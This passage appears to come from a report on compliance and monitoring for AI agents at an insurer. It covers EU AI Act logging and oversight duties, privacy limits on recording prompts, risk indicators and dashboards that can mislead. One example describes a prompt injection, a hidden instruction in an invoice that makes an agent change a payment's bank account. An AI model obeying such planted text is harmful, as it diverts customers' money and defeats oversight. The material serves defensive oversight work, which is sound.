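The EU AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. The Act's list also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not settling household claims, so the insurer's claims agents are probably outside it. But an agent that shortlists job applicants for the insurer's Dublin office would probably be high-risk.

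The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The insurer would be both if it built the recruitment agent itself.

| Article | Main duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make the system able to record events automatically | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Provider |
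| 19 | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Assign competent, trained people with authority to oversee the system; monitor it; keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Deployer |

Article 19, at artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 26* limit the retention duties to logs under the company's control. If a vendor hosts the recruitment agent, the vendor and the insurer may each hold part of the record. The insurer can match the two parts if it stores the vendor's job number with every application.

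Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so a product that deletes its logs after 180 days, as Microsoft's Copilot log did by default in 2025, would fall just short of the six months required for a high-risk system. As of June 2026, GitLab's *Sessions* kept records for only 30 days after a session's last activity. A company that needs the records for longer would have to export them before then.

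Six months is only the minimum, because the retention period has to suit the system's purpose. If job applicants can challenge a rejection for a year, the insurer has good reason to keep the relevant logs for at least that long.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to believe it presents a risk as the Act defines it. They must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The compliance view should show when somebody first had reason for concern, who decided whether to suspend the agent, and when each notice went out.

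If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution can fulfil the Act's general monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules. It keeps the AI logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires. It must still assign competent people to oversee the system.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The amended text still requires providers to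 keep logs, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart isn't enough to prove human oversight. It looks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers them to step in, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These items are advice on how to comply, and Article 26 doesn't list them, although it does require capable overseers with authority. The governance framework by Reid and colleagues is also guidance and creates no legal duties.

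A compliance dashboard can label each requirement as law, contract, guidance or company policy. For example, missing logs for the recruitment agent may break the law once the legal duties take effect, while a missing escalation diagram may only go against guidance.

### Limits on recording prompts and staff activity

Article 26's six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no standard retention period for prompts. A company needs a lawful purpose for keeping personal data and must delete or anonymise it when that purpose no longer requires it. The insurer therefore can't keep every prompt indefinitely in case it becomes useful.

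Prompts can reveal personal details about employees as well as customers. A claims handler might ask an agent to simplify a letter because she is dyslexic, or to help her explain an absence to her manager, but neither detail would help the insurer check a payment.

Dashboards make it easy to use such records for a new purpose. GitLab's session view includes the developer's prompt, and Snowflake ranks the people who invoke agents most. A Microsoft (2026) notice describes an export that lists everyone who used an agent in the previous 30 days. Microsoft says the list helps with licensing reviews, but a manager could also use it to criticise people who rarely use agents. The insurer would have to justify that use separately.

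If the insurer used an AI system to rate employees based on their prompts, that system could itself be high-risk. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. National employment law may also require employers to consult a works council.

Close monitoring could also reduce what the insurer sees. Some NIST workshop participants said it was hard to know which AI systems staff were using, including on personal devices. If handlers believe managers read their prompts to rate their performance, more may switch to personal accounts, and the insurer would lose the records of those prompts.

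Removing names doesn't always make a record anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' warning that the times and details of an agent's activity can help someone identify its user. If only one handler works on Saturday evenings, a session from Saturday at 7.10pm identifies her. For trend charts, the insurer could show figures only for groups of at least ten people and leave out exact times.

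Every restriction makes investigators' work harder, and how much harder depends on what the company removes. A customer's invoice, for instance, might contain a hidden instruction that makes an agent change the bank account for a payment.

| Record available | What an investigator can establish | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Times and tool names only | The agent opened a document and then made a payment | Finding the hidden instruction |
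| Text with codes in place of names and account numbers | The instruction changed the account, and the same account appears in other claims | Contacting the people affected, until someone reverses the codes |
| Full text, with restricted access | Everything that the software recorded | Starting quickly, if approval takes hours; spotting patterns, if few people can search |

The insurer can measure how much redaction hinders investigations. It could give one group of investigators redacted records of 20 past incidents and another group the full records. If the group with redacted records explains 11 incidents and the group with full records explains the same 11 plus seven more, the insurer can check which redacted fields mattered in those seven. It might then restore the text of customers' documents, for example, while continuing to redact handlers' prompts.

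Restricted access shouldn't delay an emergency stop. The person on duty can pause the payment agent based on the amount, the account and the flag, then request the full text. Each request should state a reason and expire after a set time. Compliance staff should review the list of requests, because someone who can read every prompt can misuse them.

### Five indicators for the risk team

A risk indicator needs a numerator, a denominator and a planned response for when it crosses a threshold. Without a denominator, 12 incidents could mean either careful work or a crisis. The thresholds below are examples for household payments, and the insurer would need to adjust them to its losses and staffing.

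| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Threshold and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Payments with a matching trace | All automated payments in the ledger | Below 98% on any day: find the missing route |
| Incidents per consequential action | Serious incidents | Automated payments in the same quarter | 20 or more per 450,000: lower the payment limit and investigate |
| Time to detect | Incidents detected within an hour | All incidents from that quarter, including those found later | Below 90%: retest the monitors |
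| Time to stop | Incidents in which the harmful actions ended within 15 minutes of detection | All incidents that needed a stop | Any failure: repeat the shutdown exercise |
| Overrides | Agents' decisions that reviewers reversed | Agents' decisions that reviewers examined | Less than half or more than double the usual share: check a sample |

**Coverage** here means coverage of actions, not agents, because the number of undiscovered agents is unknown. The insurer should calculate it separately for each type of consequential action, including payments, disclosures of personal data, messages to outsiders and deletions. In a combined figure, a million well-recorded messages could hide a thousand payments with no trace.

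**Incidents** in this example are cases serious enough for a formal investigation, such as an unauthorised payment, and don't include ordinary mistakes in assessing a claim. Suppose the insurer usually has 12 incidents in a quarter with 450,000 automated payments, or about 2.7 per 100,000. If the incidents are independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more in about 2% of quarters. A threshold of 14 would lead to many needless investigations, because chance alone would produce 14 or more in about a third of quarters.

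The count of known incidents also rises when monitoring improves. If the insurer detects 36% of its incidents, 12 known incidents suggest a true total of about 33. If detection then improves to 72% while behaviour stays the same, the count will double to about 24. The risk team should therefore show the monitors' latest test results beside the incident rate. It should also report losses, since one payment of £50,000 can matter more than a dozen payments of £20.

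**Time to detect** is the time from a harmful action until a monitor or person first identifies it. Suppose the insurer finds 11 incidents after ten minutes and one after 60 days. The median is ten minutes and the mean is about five days. Neither figure reveals the 60-day case, so the dashboard should also show the longest delay.

Like late appeals, incidents that nobody has found yet make recent months look better than they were. When an old incident is found, the insurer should add it to the quarter when it happened. Adding it only to the current quarter would make the earlier monitoring look more effective than it was.

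**Time to stop** is the time from detection to the last harmful action by the agent or its helpers. The payment system's log is a better guide to when that action happened than the time someone pressed the pause button.

The **override rate** should be the percentage of human-reviewed decisions that reviewers reversed. If reviewers examine 500 decisions and reverse 50, the rate is 10%. Dividing the same 50 by all 450,000 payments gives 0.01%, which mainly reflects how few decisions people examined.

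A low override rate can mean that the agents are reliable or that reviewers approve whatever they see. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes default settings that require a person's approval before an agent changes or deletes something. Hundreds of these requests could cause alert fatigue. To check for this, the insurer could plant 20 requests that staff should reject. If they approve 12, the override rate may be low because reviewers are missing bad requests.

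Staff sometimes also override a monitor by allowing an action it blocked. The dashboard should count these overrides separately from reversals of agents' decisions, and record who allowed each action and why. Readers couldn't tell from a combined total whether staff were adding caution or reducing it.

### An average that hides the worst department

Executives usually see company-wide figures, which can improve while the most serious risk gets worse. Suppose the insurer uses agents to answer customers' enquiries, settle household claims and decide injury claims. The error rates in this example come from random samples large enough that the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

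| Department | First-quarter decisions | Wrong | Second-quarter decisions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer enquiries | 500,000 | 5,000 (1.0%) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 (0.6%) |
| Household claims | 450,000 | 9,000 (2.0%) | 450,000 | 8,100 (1.8%) |
| Injury claims | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 10,000 | 300 (3.0%) |
| Company | 960,000 | 14,100 (1.47%) | 1,460,000 | 14,400 (0.99%) |

The company's overall error rate falls by a third, although the rate for injury claims triples. Injury claims make up less than 1% of decisions in the second quarter, so they barely affect the average.

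Their effect on losses is much larger. If a wrong answer to an enquiry costs £2, a wrong household decision £50 and a wrong injury decision £10,000, the insurer's losses rise from £1.46 million to £3.42 million. Injury claims account for 88% of the new total.

Part of the improvement comes only from growth in routine work, which made no claim safer. If each department had kept its first-quarter volume, the second-quarter error rates would have produced a company average of 1.19%. The average was 0.99% because the number of easy enquiries doubled.

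Executives should see losses and error rates by department, with the largest loss first. For small departments, the dashboard should also show the number of decisions, because one mistake in 20 decisions produces an error rate of 5%. Where a single error could cause severe harm, such as disclosing thousands of medical files, the dashboard should show it even if it has happened only once.

### Session counts and status lights

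A session count measures how often people or programs used an agent, if the product counts every use. According to GitLab's documentation in June 2026, using its agentic chat did not create a session. If developers moved from chat to automated processes that create sessions, the count would rise even if they did the same amount of work. Handling a claim in three sessions instead of one would also triple the count for that claim.

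Measures of success can be misleading. In April 2026, Microsoft defined "Exception rate" as the percentage of sessions that finished without errors. A rate of 98% was therefore good, but a reader could easily think it meant that almost every session had failed. Microsoft also treated an error-free session as one in which the agent finished its task, so a payment to the wrong account could count as a success. Microsoft's June description omitted this measure and listed a count of agents with errors in their conversations instead.

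Satisfaction scores can have the same problem. ServiceNow's *AI Agent Analytics dashboard* includes an average score that is an AI estimate of how customers would rate an agent's responses, made without requiring any customer ratings. The estimate may still help find poor conversations, but executives should see it labelled "estimated" and compared with some real ratings.

A green light removes even more information. A light set to turn green when the insurer's error rate was below 1% would have turned green in the second quarter, just as losses more than doubled. An average across monitors can be equally misleading. If 19 of 20 monitors work, a reassuring score of "95% healthy" could hide the fact that the one for payments has failed.

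The colour of each status light should reflect the most serious unresolved problem. Grey can mean there isn't enough data. Each light should also show the time of its last successful test. Executives who select a light should see the rule that sets its colour and any recent change to that rule.

### When a measure becomes a target

People with a target to meet may improve the figure without improving the work. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff prioritise whatever their managers count.

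Suppose the insurer wants to monitor 90% of the agents on its register. A manager with 135 of 150 agents monitored, as in the earlier example, meets that target. Finding the 30 unseen agents would lower the figure to 75%, which gives the manager a reason not to look for them. The insurer could report newly found agents separately and set the manager a deadline for connecting them.

Administrative gaps are even easier to close on paper. The Agent 365 overview counts agents without owners, and Snowflake counts agents without governance tags. An administrator could reduce both numbers to zero in an afternoon by assigning 40 agents to one busy colleague and tagging everything "general". To check whether owners understand and can control their agents, the insurer could choose ten agents each quarter and ask their owners to explain what they do and pause them in a test.

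A speed target, such as closing 95% of flags within ten minutes, may lead reviewers to dismiss the difficult ones. A second person could reopen a random sample of closed flags and report how many need a different decision. Managers should see that result beside the average closing time and avoid paying bonuses for speed alone.

### A one-page view

A quarterly page for executives should start with the decision they need to make. The insurer might fill in the page like this, using the second-quarter figures.

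| Item | Second quarter |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Require a person's approval for every injury decision, or accept losses of about £1 million a month from these errors |
| Estimated losses | £3.42 million, up from £1.46 million |
| Largest problem | Injury claims: 3.0% of decisions wrong, up from 1.0% |
| Serious incidents in household payments | 12 in 450,000 payments; 11 found within an hour, one after 60 days |
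| Last monitoring test | Monitors caught 36 of 40 planted cases |
| Coverage of household payments | 98% |

The rest of the page should list what the insurer doesn't monitor, even though nobody can reliably quantify some of it. It would also help to show who is in a position to act on each risk, as Reid and colleagues' framework does.

| Not monitored | Why it matters | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
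| Steps inside the vendor's fraud checker | It scores household claims before payment | The vendor, under its contract |
| About 100 household payments a day with no matching trace | At £1,840 each, they total £184,000 a day | The claims systems manager |
| At least 30 agents that probably exist but nobody has found | Some may read customer data or make decisions | Department heads and the IT team |
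| Staff use of AI on personal accounts | Customer data may leave the company | Department heads, by providing approved tools and clear rules |
| Instructions and owners of customers' agents | One person could file many false claims | The insurer, by checking identities and limiting the rate of claims |

Each item needs a named person and a review date. It should stay on the page until the insurer starts monitoring it or an executive formally accepts the risk, with the reason and an expiry date on record.
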